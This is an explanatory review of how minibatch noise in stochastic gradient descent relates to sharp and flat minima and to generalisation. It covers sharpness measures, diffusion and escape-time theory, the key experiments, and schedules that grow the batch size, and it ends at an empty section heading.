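# Loss instability under minibatch SGD, sharp minima and generalisation

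## The minibatch loss, sharpness and generalisation

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or a variant such as Adam, is the standard way to train a neural network. A network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on a given example, and training lowers the average loss by changing the weights a little at a time. Averaging over the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so SGD calculates each change from a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch. The next step uses another minibatch, so the function that SGD descends keeps changing.

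In classical optimisation this variation is mostly a nuisance, because it stops the method from settling. Many deep learning researchers think it also helps by steering networks away from sharp minima of the loss, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss, and towards flat ones. They also think networks in flat minima make fewer mistakes on new data, though both claims have serious critics.

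### One update, two readings

Write θ for the vector of weights, N for the number of training examples and ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on example i. The full-batch loss is the average over the training set:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ), summing over all N examples.

The minibatch loss is the average over the set B of b examples that SGD draws for one step:

L_B(θ) = (1/b) Σ ℓ_i(θ), summing over the examples in B.

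The gradient ∇L_B(θ) lists the slope of the minibatch loss in each weight. SGD moves against it:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L_B(θ),

where η is the learning rate. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, gave 32 to 512 examples as the usual range for b. At b = N the randomness disappears and SGD becomes full-batch gradient descent.

Taken literally, the update is an exact descent step on a function that exists for one step only. But one can also add and subtract the full-batch gradient:

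θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ) − η [∇L_B(θ) − ∇L(θ)].

Now the method descends a single fixed function, L, and the bracket is a random disturbance that averages to zero over the draw of the batch. That bracket is the gradient noise. Takase, Karakida and Asoh (2020), in *Self-paced Data Augmentation for Training Neural Networks*, set out both readings side by side. They called the step-to-step fluctuation of the minibatch loss "loss function instability", a term from Takase, Oyama and Kurihara (2018), in *Why Does Large Batch Training Result in Poor Generalization?*

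The two readings are algebraically equivalent, but simplifying them can lead to different results. The second makes it natural to replace the bracket with the random kicks of Brownian motion, which physicists have many tools for analysing. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) works through a one-weight case in which this replacement fails. Each minibatch loss in the example has the form L₀ + Gθ + ½Hθ², with a random slope G that averages zero and a random curvature H with mean λ and variance Γ. Under real SGD, the long-run variance of θ stays finite only if ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ), whereas the usual Brownian approximation requires only ηΓ < 2λ. With λ = 1, η = 1 and Γ = 1.5, the approximation predicts that the weight stays near the minimum indefinitely, but under the actual update its expected squared distance from the minimum grows by at least half at every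 step.

The noise-based explanation still holds, since correcting the noise term gives the right condition, and the discrepancy shrinks as the learning rate approaches zero. But practical learning rates are not close to zero, so results that rely on the Brownian approximation need to be checked against the discrete update.

### What varies between batches

How far the minibatch loss strays from the full-batch loss at fixed weights is a question in survey sampling, with an exact answer. Let σ² be the variance of the individual losses ℓ_i(θ) across the training set. If SGD draws b different examples at random, then

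Var(L_B) = (σ²/b) · (N − b)/(N − 1).

The first factor is the ordinary variance of an average of b independent draws. The second corrects for sampling without replacement and falls from 1 at b = 1 to 0 at b = N. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove the equivalent identity for gradients. They give each example an indicator that is 1 if it is in the batch and 0 otherwise. Any two indicators have a slight negative correlation, because including one example leaves fewer places for the other. Adding up the variances and covariances gives the formula, and the same sum works for anything that SGD averages over a batch, including the loss.

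CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has N = 50,000 training images. If the individual losses have a standard deviation σ of 1, the minibatch loss fluctuates by about 0.18 at batch size 32 and by about 0.015 at batch size 4,096. But σ changes during training. As a network comes to fit every example almost perfectly, all the individual losses approach zero, and so does the fluctuation, whatever the batch size. Takase, Karakida and Asoh tracked the variance of the minibatch loss while the weights were changing, so their curves mix the effect of sampling with the effect of training.

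All of this concerns the height of the loss. Near any point v, a minibatch loss has three parts that can differ from batch to batch:

L_B(θ) ≈ L_B(v) + g_B · (θ − v) + ½ (θ − v)ᵀ H_B (θ − v).

The minibatch loss has a height L_B(v), a slope g_B and a curvature H_B, all of which vary from batch to batch. Variation in height is the easiest to see. *Traversing the noise of dynamic mini-batch sub-sampled loss functions* (2019) plots the loss over a slice of weight space, drawing a new batch for every point. The plotted surface is full of jumps because each batch's loss has a different offset. The SGD update doesn't use the height, only the slope.

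The variance of the minibatch loss can be a misleading guide to the noise in its gradient. Suppose the training set has two examples with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², and SGD draws one at a time. At θ = 0, which minimises the average loss, both losses equal ½, so the minibatch loss has zero variance. But the slopes are −1 and +1, so one example moves the weight up by η, the other moves it down by η, and SGD never comes to rest. Now suppose the losses are ½θ² and ½θ² + 1. They differ by 1 at every θ, so a plot of the training loss never stops jumping, but both have slope θ, so SGD follows the same path as full-batch gradient descent.

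Minibatch losses can also differ only in curvature. The losses ¼θ² and ¾θ² have the same height and slope at θ = 0, so SGD that starts there stays there. At θ = 1, their slopes are 0.5 and 1.5. The gradient noise here grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum, which is what Γ describes in the example of Ignashin and colleagues.

In real training, the variations in height, slope and curvature between minibatches tend to rise and fall together. All three quantities are averages over the batch, so their variances scale with the same factor, (1/b)(N − b)/(N − 1). An experiment that changes only the batch size therefore changes all three variations at once and cannot show which of them matters. Some later measures are meant to be more specific, such as Batch Sharpness, which Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) define in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* as the expected curvature of the minibatch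 loss along its own gradient.

### Measuring sharpness

The Hessian H of the full-batch loss is the matrix of its second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in weight i changes as weight j moves. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for a small displacement δ of the weights the rise in loss is

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues are large and the vast majority are close to zero, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026). A network with a million weights has a million eigenvalues, so researchers usually reduce them to a single number in one of three ways.

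The most common measure of sharpness is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. "Sharpness" without a qualifier means this quantity. The trace of H, the sum of all its eigenvalues, describes the typical direction. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight raises the loss on average by about ½s² times the trace. The last measure is the worst rise in loss within a small ball of radius ρ around the minimum, and computing it requires no second derivatives. For a tiny ball this rise is about ½ρ²λ_max, but for a larger one it reflects features of the landscape that derivatives at the minimum miss. Keskar and colleagues used a box instead of a ball, with longer sides along larger weights, and expressed the worst rise as a percentage of one plus the loss. They stopped the search after ten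 iterations to save computation, so their figures can understate the true maximum.

The measures can disagree about which of two minima is sharper. For example, a network with 1,000 weights could have one minimum where one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are 0, and another where every eigenvalue is 0.5. The first is 200 times sharper by the largest eigenvalue, but the second is five times sharper by the trace (500 against 100). *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) argues more generally that each of these measures reflects only part of the spectrum.

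Sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the network's function stays the same. For example, a network with two weights and output uvx, trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1, has loss L = ½(uv − 1)². Every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum and gives the same function, but λ_max there is u² + v², which is 2 at u = v = 1 and just over 100 at u = 10, v = 0.1. To reduce this dependence, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, multiply each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the corresponding weight before taking eigenvalues. Their adaptive version gives 2 at both points here.

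A flat minimum is one around which the loss rises slowly over a fairly wide neighbourhood, and a sharp minimum is one around which it rises quickly. The terms are relative, with no threshold between them. A sharp minimum need not be steep in every direction. Around the sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues examined, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

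### The generalisation gap

A network generalises well if it does well on examples outside the training set. The generalisation gap is the difference between its performance on new data and on the training data. Cheng and colleagues define it as the expected loss over the whole data distribution minus the training loss, and use the standard estimate, test loss minus training loss. Older papers on batch size use the phrase differently. Keskar and colleagues used "generalization gap" to mean the drop in test accuracy when switching from small to large batches, which reached 5% in their experiments. A network with a small gap in the first sense can still be poor, since one that does equally badly on new and training data has a gap of zero. But if two networks both fit the training set perfectly, the one with the smaller gap also has the lower test error.

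The usual intuition linking flatness to generalisation is that the loss landscape on new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training landscape. If the shift is 0.1 in a single weight, the loss rises by 0.005 at a minimum with curvature 1 and by 0.5 at one with curvature 100. A second argument, from information theory, is that a flat minimum can be described with few digits per weight, because rounding does little harm, and models with short descriptions tend to generalise better. Neither argument is a proof, since the first assumes that the test landscape is a shifted copy and the second has the problem that flatness depends on the units of the weights.

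### Many minima

The link between sharpness and generalisation matters because a network can have many minima. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so an enormous number of weight settings fit the training data. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is x = (1, 1) with target 1. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero training loss, including (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9). But on the new input (1, 0), the model outputs 0.5 with the first pair and 10 with the second.

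Large networks are in the same position. Their global minima typically form connected regions of weight space, as Huang and Deng describe, and in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook of deep learning theory, "optimization selects one solution from this set". These solutions can differ greatly in how well they generalise. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) compares SGD from ordinary random starting weights with SGD from deliberately bad ones. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but the bad start lowered test accuracy by up to 40% on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10. Adding data augmentation, momentum and a penalty on large weights removed the gap. The result therefore shows that SGD can reach bad minima, but not that ordinary training ends up in them.

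Recent theory suggests that bad minima may be rare. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learning rule that chooses weights uniformly at random from all the bounded settings that fit the training data. They prove that such a network generalises if a much smaller network could also express the true function. If the large network has width W and depth D, the small one has width w and depth d, and there are n training examples, the error rate is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the large network has about nine million weights, but wdWD is only 300,000. The bound holds because a large network can contain the small one in a vast number of ways, and these settings take up much more volume than the ones that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. No optimiser can make this random draw in practice, so the theorem describes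 the set of minima but not where SGD lands within it.

*How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) gives similar evidence for simpler models, where all but an exponentially small fraction of the perfectly fitting solutions perform almost alike. But over a large range of settings, gradient descent performs differently from these typical solutions, so the optimiser need not end up at one of them. It is still unsettled how much of good generalisation comes from the architecture and how much from the path of training, and the case for flat minima depends on the path of training contributing substantially.

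The argument that minibatch SGD improves generalisation through flat minima has two steps. Variation between batches leads SGD to flat minima, and flat minima lead to low test error. A small study by Johannsen (2026), *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found results consistent with this argument. The large-batch network had a top Hessian eigenvalue 11.8 times that of the small-batch network, and it generalised worse by 1.61 percentage points. But this comparison cannot establish either step. The smaller batch changed the variation between batches in the loss's height, slope and curvature together, and the flatter minimum and lower error could both be effects of batch size without one causing the other.

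## First view: batch noise moves training out of sharp minima

The first view treats SGD as descent on the full-batch loss with random kicks added. A kick large enough to move the weights out of a narrow valley may be too small to move them out of a wide one, so over many steps the weights tend to end up in wide valleys. The view also assumes that solutions in wide valleys generalise better, an idea older than its link with batch noise.

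### Why a flat minimum should generalise

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) based their argument on the number of bits needed to describe a trained network. Each weight needs only enough precision to keep the network's outputs almost unchanged. One bit halves the interval in which a weight can lie, so a weight between −1 and 1 takes three or four bits if it tolerates an error of 0.1 either way, and about ten if it tolerates only 0.001. Around each solution, they drew the largest possible box of weights that keeps the outputs nearly the same. The number of bits is, up to a constant, minus the sum of the logarithms of the box's half-widths. A flat minimum therefore has a short description because its box is large.

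Short descriptions help generalisation because there are few of them. At most 2^k networks can be described in k bits, so if k is small compared with the number of training examples N, a bad network among them is unlikely to fit every example by luck. For a network that makes no training errors, this counting argument limits the test error rate to roughly k ln 2/N. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 weights, the limit is about 5% at 3.3 bits per weight and about 14% at 10 bits.

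Hochreiter and Schmidhuber searched for flat minima by adding a penalty for description length to the training error. In one task, a network with 20 hidden units had to decide from 200 noisy points whether the horizontal coordinate was above zero, and no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained without the penalty averaged 1.22 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained with it averaged 0.08 points above. The penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units. This is good evidence that short descriptions help in tiny networks, but batch noise played no part in finding these minima.

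The argument that the test loss is a shifted version of the training loss also favours flat minima, but it relies on the questionable assumption that sharp and flat minima shift equally far. If new data change the slope near a one-weight minimum of curvature h by a fixed amount e, the minimum moves by e/h, and the loss at the old position exceeds the new minimum by e²/(2h). This excess is smaller at sharper minima. The argument therefore favours flat minima only if the change in slope is larger at sharp minima by enough to outweigh their higher curvature.

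PAC-Bayes bounds, from learning theory, avoid this assumption (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing the data, fix a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation s around some reference weights θ₀, such as the starting point. After training, blur the solution θ with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

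test error ≤ training error + √[(K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)], where K = |θ − θ₀|²/(2s²).

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from the blur. At a flat minimum, a large s barely raises the training error, and it makes K small. If training moved the weights a distance of 10 from θ₀ and N = 50,000, then s = 0.1 adds about 0.22 to the bound on the error rate, while s = 0.05 adds about 0.45. Flatness therefore tightens the bound, as does staying close to θ₀.

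### Small and large batches compared

Keskar and colleagues linked batch size to flatness in an experiment that most later work builds on. They trained six classification networks with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. For both batch sizes, they used Adam, started from five random points and trained until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case. The table gives average test accuracy and the largest percentage rise in loss when each weight w can move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1).

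| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
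| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

The large-batch solution was less accurate in all six cases, and between 9 and about 220 times sharper. Keskar and colleagues also plotted the training and test loss along the straight line αθ_L + (1 − α)θ_S, for α from −1 to 2, which passes through a small-batch solution θ_S and a large-batch solution θ_L. The valley around θ_L was much narrower than the one around θ_S, and the same was true along a curved path between them.

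Two further results suggest that small-batch training explores the loss surface. Keskar and colleagues saved a small-batch run after each of its 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and continued training from each saved point with large batches. Continuations from the earliest epochs ended at sharp minima with poor accuracy, but those from later epochs ended at flatter minima and generalised well. They also found that small-batch solutions lay three to ten times farther from the starting point than large-batch ones. This distance is a problem for the PAC-Bayes argument. The blur s² that produces a given rise in training loss is inversely proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so K grows as the squared distance times the trace. A solution ten times farther away would therefore need a trace a hundred times smaller to have the same K.

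Other results weaken the link between sharpness and accuracy. With large batches, the MNIST network became about 170 times sharper and lost only 0.22 points of accuracy, whereas the deep CIFAR-100 network became 33 times sharper and lost more than five. Random flips, rotations and shifts of the training images raised large-batch accuracy on the deep CIFAR-10 network to 90.26%, slightly above the small-batch baseline of 89.82%, but the solution's sharpness was still 469. Small batches also give more updates per epoch, so training length may account for part of the gap. The experiment showed that batch size, sharpness and test accuracy were often correlated, but did not establish why.

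### SGD as diffusion

The usual mathematical model of the noise comes from physics, where it describes a particle in a liquid. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i, and let C be the covariance matrix of these gradients across the training set. A minibatch gradient averages b of them, so when b is much smaller than N its noise has covariance C/b. If b is also large enough for the central limit theorem, the noise is roughly Gaussian, and the update becomes

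θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ) + (η/√b) ε, with ε drawn from a Gaussian of covariance C.

Now count each step as an amount η of time. One unit of time contains 1/η steps, and each step adds noise of covariance η²C/b, so the noise that accumulates per unit of time has covariance (η/b)C. Letting the step shrink while holding η/b fixed gives a stochastic differential equation, the continuous version of a random walk on a slope:

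dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/b) C^½ dW,

where W is Brownian motion. The learning rate and batch size now appear only through the noise scale η/b. If someone doubles both, each step covers twice as much time and there are half as many steps per epoch, so the loss should follow the same curve against epochs.

Inside a single valley, the pull towards the bottom balances the noise. For one weight with curvature h and gradient variance C, the long-run variance of the weight is (η/b)C/(2h). Much of the theory then assumes that C equals the Hessian, so the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. There is a reason to expect this for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label). The Hessian is the average of g_i g_iᵀ minus a remainder, which averages to zero if the network's probabilities match the true ones. Near a minimum the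 mean gradient is almost zero, so the average of g_i g_iᵀ is close to the covariance C.

The assumption fails for squared loss when the network fits the data perfectly. If f is the output and y the target, each example's gradient is (f − y)∇f, which is zero when f = y, while the Hessian is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, which is usually nonzero. Such a minimum can be very sharp and have no gradient noise. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) derives the noise exactly for several solvable models and shows that it takes different forms in different kinds of minima. How noise moves training out of sharp minima therefore depends on the loss function and on how completely the network fits the data.

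### How long an escape takes

A simple case is one weight in a valley whose rim is ΔL higher than its floor, with noise of the same strength everywhere. Here T = (η/2b)C plays the role of temperature. At equilibrium, the flow of probability down the slope, p × L′, balances the flow that noise drives from regions of high probability to regions of low probability, −T × p′, so p is proportional to exp(−L/T). The weight is thus about exp(−ΔL/T) times as likely to be near the rim as near the floor, and the typical wait before it crosses the rim grows as exp(ΔL/T). The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out this escape problem in 1940 for chemical reactions.

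With uniform noise, curvature affects only the factor in front of the exponential. SGD differs because its noise depends on where the weights are. If C = h, the temperature at the floor is ηh/(2b), so a sharper valley is also a hotter one, and curvature enters the exponent. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, derived the mean escape time for many weights:

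τ = (2π/|h_b|) exp[ (2bΔL/η) ( s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b| ) ].

Here h_a is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, and h_b is the negative curvature at the saddle point. The number s, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the climb over which the temperature at the minimum applies. The number of steps is τ/η.

Suppose η = 0.01, b = 10, ΔL = 0.05, s = ½ and |h_b| = 10. The weights then take about 1.4 million steps to escape a valley with h_a = 10, and about 205 million to escape one with h_a = 5. Doubling the batch size raises the escape time from the sharper valley to roughly 30 billion steps. Xie and colleagues explain Keskar's result by arguing that large batches would also leave sharp minima eventually, but not within any practical training run. They also show that, at equilibrium, the probability of finding the weights in a valley is proportional to its escape time.

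The derivation assumes that the loss is close to quadratic around both the minimum and the saddle point, that the weights settle into equilibrium within a valley before leaving it, and that one path dominates the escape. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian with covariance H/b and weak enough that escapes are rare, which in practice means that ΔL is more than about six times the temperature.

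Xie and colleagues checked the link between noise and curvature on a three-layer MNIST network and found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the two matrices after training. They then started SGD 100 times per setting from minima of a standard ten-dimensional test function and of small networks with ten hidden neurons, and recorded how long it took to leave. The logarithm of the escape rate was close to linear in the batch size, in 1/η and in the inverse of the curvature, as the formula requires. For the small networks, they did not know where the passes between valleys were, so they counted an escape whenever any weight had moved more than 0.05 from its start. The tests support the dependence of the escape rate on noise and curvature, but do not show that larger networks move between valleys by this route. Experiments that add artificial noise to full-batch training test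 more directly whether the shape of the noise matters.

### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

If the diffusion model is right, raising the learning rate should have the same effect as shrinking the batch. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* by varying both. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000, and kept the runs that fitted about 100% of the training set. As the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/b, rose, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell and accuracy on held-out examples improved. Runs with different batch sizes but the same ratio reached similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with η = 0.001 and b = 128 had almost the same learning curve as one with η = 0.005 and b = 640.

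Their theoretical explanation uses the variance of the weights inside a valley. With C = H, every weight direction has variance η/(2b), and the average loss above the minimum is (η/4b) times the trace of H, so at a given level of loss, a larger η/b goes with a smaller trace. This relation holds after the weights have settled and does not by itself explain how SGD reached that valley. To explain that, they compared two valleys under uniform noise. At equilibrium, the probability of being in each valley depends on its depth and width. Noisier training has a higher temperature, which makes depth matter less relative to width.

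They also trained networks with a quarter or half of the labels replaced at random. Among MNIST networks that had memorised the random labels, those trained with a larger η/b classified clean examples better, and the correlation between η/b and the norm of the Hessian was −0.58. This evidence is useful because all the networks compared fit their training data. But it is only correlational, and η/b could improve accuracy and flatten the minimum separately.

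### The Bayesian version

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, asked why depth and width should both count. In Bayesian statistics, one compares models by their evidence, the probability that a model gives to the data after averaging over its possible weights. If κ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, A is the summed training loss plus penalty at a minimum and Λ_i are the eigenvalues of its Hessian, the contribution of that minimum is approximately

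exp{ −[ A + ½ Σ ln(Λ_i/κ) ] }.

The sum is the penalty for sharpness. With κ = 1 and a single weight, raising Λ from 1 to 100 has the same effect as raising the summed loss by 2.3. Curvature enters only relative to κ, which let Smith and Le answer the objection that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling the weights changes the curvature, but κ must change too, and the two effects cancel.

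Smith and Le expected gradients to pull SGD towards deep minima and noise to push it towards broad ones, so that some intermediate amount of noise would be best. In a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 MNIST images, test accuracy did peak at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size b grew in proportion to the learning rate η across two orders of magnitude. It also grew in proportion to the training set size N once N was above about 20,000 images. Both results follow if the noise scale determines which batch size is best. They write the noise scale as η(N/b − 1) because they sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it.

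These scaling laws are strong evidence that the noise scale controls generalisation in this setting, but weaker evidence about flatness. Computing the Bayesian evidence for a deep network requires its whole Hessian, and Smith and Le computed it only for a simple linear classifier. Their argument that noise selects minima with high Bayesian evidence is exact only when the noise is equally strong in all directions, which they acknowledge is untrue of SGD. A penalty on large weights also considerably shrank the gap between small-batch and full-batch training, so noise was not the only way to reduce it.

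### Discrete steps and noise that is not Gaussian

The main objection to the diffusion model is that SGD takes steps of finite size. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) credits the clearest form of this objection to Yaida, who pointed out that most derivations let the time step go to zero while holding the square root of the learning rate η finite, although the time step is the learning rate. In the toy model of Ignashin and colleagues, when a single weight has constant curvature λ and constant gradient noise, the true long-run variance is 2/(2 − ηλ) times the diffusion model's value. It is 5% larger at ηλ = 0.1 and twice as large at ηλ = 1. As ηλ approaches 2, the true variance grows without limit while the diffusion model's stays finite.

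Defenders such as Ignashin and colleagues reply by correcting the noise term. They add the missing squared mean gradient, which a discrete step contributes to the spread of the weights at the same order as the noise. This correction restores agreement with SGD to second order in η. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* likewise models step size and noise together. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) works with discrete steps instead of taking the continuous limit, and finds that the older theory agrees well with its results at small learning rates.

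Experiments also show limits to the model. Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 50 by the same factor, and the learning curves matched only up to a point. Beyond it they separated, more so with a smaller training set. Smith and Le saw no serious error in their small network up to a learning rate of about 3, but peak accuracy fell quickly above that. The reply therefore works for moderate steps, but it does not justify using the simple escape formula in the sharpest directions, where ηλ is close to 2 and the noise is supposed to drive escape.

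Batch noise may also have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which would make very large kicks more common. Şimşekli and colleagues argued for this in 2019. Xie and colleagues objected that this analysis pooled the noise of all the weights as if they shared one distribution, and that a mixture of wide and narrow Gaussians would look heavy-tailed. When they recomputed the noise across minibatches, its size looked approximately Gaussian for batches larger than 16, on MNIST and in a larger network on CIFAR-10. Smith and Le found something similar for one weight of an untrained network, where the distribution of individual examples' gradients had two peaks but that of averages over 30 examples had a single peak and was slightly skewed.

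This answer is reasonable for ordinary batch sizes, though it has been checked on few networks. *Convergence rates and approximation results for SGD and its continuous-time counterpart* (2020) explains that the diffusion equation approximates SGD better than a noise-free equation when the noise is close to Gaussian, but may be no better otherwise.

### Choosing a valley early

Equilibrium is a harder assumption to defend, since the escape times in the example above run to millions of steps. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by placing the choice of valley early in training, when the barriers are low. Yang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with SGD and, at a series of checkpoints, switched to full-batch gradient descent, which moves the weights to the bottom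 of whichever valley they are in. Later checkpoints led to flatter endpoints. After a certain time, all the endpoints made nearly the same mistakes on the test set, which Yang and colleagues took as a sign that the weights had frozen into one valley.

They repeated this for learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. When η/b was larger, freezing came later in the diffusion model's time units and the final solutions were flatter. A simulation with two equally deep valleys shows how later freezing could lead to flatter solutions. At any fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley because the weights can easily leave either one. But as training proceeds, the barrier between the valleys grows and both valleys widen, which strengthens the preference. Stronger noise keeps the weights able to move between valleys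 until that later stage, so more runs end in the flatter one, although neither valley is unstable for the optimiser.

The simulation assumes noise proportional to the Hessian and a landscape that flattens along the training direction, so it shows that the mechanism can work under those conditions. In the real network, part of the measured flattening came from weights changing scale between layers, which did not alter the network's function. Test accuracy also varied little across settings, so the experiment is much more informative about where SGD ends up than about how well it generalises. Yang and colleagues conclude that the learning rate and batch size schedules control when a network settles into a valley.

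## Schedules that make the loss unstable early and stable late

If noise affects which valley a network settles in, as the experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest, it makes sense to vary the noise during training. A run could start with strong noise, so that the weights don't settle too soon, and end with weak noise, so that they reach the valley floor. Engineers can weaken the noise by lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch. *Removing Noise in On-Line Search using Adaptive Batch Sizes*, a paper from 1996, proposed starting with one example per step and enlarging the batch only when necessary. It dealt with linear models, whose loss has a single valley, so the aim was faster convergence. Two papers from 2017 and 2018 linked growing batches to the search for better minima.

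### Simulated annealing and a loss that keeps changing

Both papers compare training to simulated annealing, a search method modelled on the slow cooling of metals. At each step the method proposes a random change. It accepts any change that lowers the loss, and it accepts one that raises the loss by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during the search. At T = 0.1 it accepts a rise of 0.1 about 37% of the time, but at T = 0.01 only about once in 22,000 tries. The search can therefore climb out of poor minima early on, then settles as T falls.

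Takase, Oyama and Kurihara treat simulated annealing and minibatch training as methods that add randomness to gradient descent and gradually remove it. Annealing moves the weights at random over a fixed loss function, while minibatch training, if one takes the SGD update literally, always steps downhill on a loss function that changes at every step. They call this change loss function instability. Small batches increase it, so they propose starting with a small batch and enlarging it as training proceeds.

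The minibatch loss changes from step to step, which can push a weight out of a shallow dip in the full-batch loss. Suppose the weight is on the wall of the dip, where a full-batch slope of 0.1 pushes it back towards the bottom, and the slopes of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1. If minibatch slopes are roughly Gaussian, about 29% of batches of 32 push the weight outwards, compared with fewer than one in a billion batches of 4,096. With large batches, the loss function therefore barely changes between steps, and the weights explore less widely.

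This calculation does not use curvature. It explains how SGD leaves shallow dips, but it needs a further assumption, such as noise that grows with curvature, to explain why SGD would prefer flat ones. A narrower dip of the same depth has steeper walls, so fewer batches push the weight uphill, although the weight has less distance to travel to escape.

In the doctoral thesis *Controlling Exploration and Convergence for Effective Training of Neural Networks*, Takase (2018) found that networks trained with growing batches overfitted less than networks trained with a fixed batch size. With growing batches, the weights also searched more widely in the first half of training than in the second, as intended. This is good evidence that batch size controls exploration, but a wide search can still end in a sharp region. Takase also proposed choosing the learning rate at each epoch to minimise the training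 loss, and the chosen rate generally rose and then fell. Takase explained that simulated annealing itself does not work effectively on neural networks, so it is useful only as an analogy for exploring first and converging later.

### The same schedule from the noise scale

In *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) reached the same schedule by considering the noise scale. Dividing the learning rate by five and multiplying the batch size by five both reduce the noise scale fivefold. If the schedule works through that reduction, the two should be interchangeable.

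They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, a standard image classifier. One schedule divided the learning rate by five at each of several points, another multiplied the batch size by five at the same points, and a third did the second at the first point and the first thereafter. Plotted against epochs, the three curves of training loss were almost identical, and so were the curves of test accuracy. The result held for SGD with and without momentum (a running average of past gradients) and for Adam. Larger batches mean fewer updates, and Smith and colleagues pushed this further by also raising the initial learning rate and momentum:

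| Schedule | Weight updates | Median test accuracy, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate falls, batch stays at 128 | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Batch grows from 128 | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
| Batch grows from 640, initial learning rate five times higher | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
| Batch grows from 3,200, momentum also raised from 0.9 to 0.98 | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, two runs with a falling learning rate reached 78.7% and 77.8% accuracy. Two runs that enlarged the batch at the first step of the schedule reached 78.1% and 76.8%, using fewer than half as many updates.

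This is strong evidence that the two schedules are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that noise is the reason. An epoch has N/b steps, and each step moves the weights by η times the gradient. Movement along the full-batch gradient per epoch is therefore proportional to ηN/b, as is the noise scale, and both schedules reduce this movement equally. *AdaBatch* (2017) compares the total update over an epoch for small and large batches in this way, and concludes that a growing batch can mimic learning rate decay. Every schedule in the table also started from the same noise scale, so the comparison cannot show whether strong noise early in training helps.

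Smith and colleagues offered an explanation in terms of flatness. In physical systems, slow cooling helps find the lowest state, which may be sharp, while cooling in sudden steps can trap the system in a higher but broader minimum. They suspected that something similar explains why researchers had come to prefer abrupt drops in the learning rate to gradual ones, but they did not measure sharpness to check.

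### Self-paced augmentation

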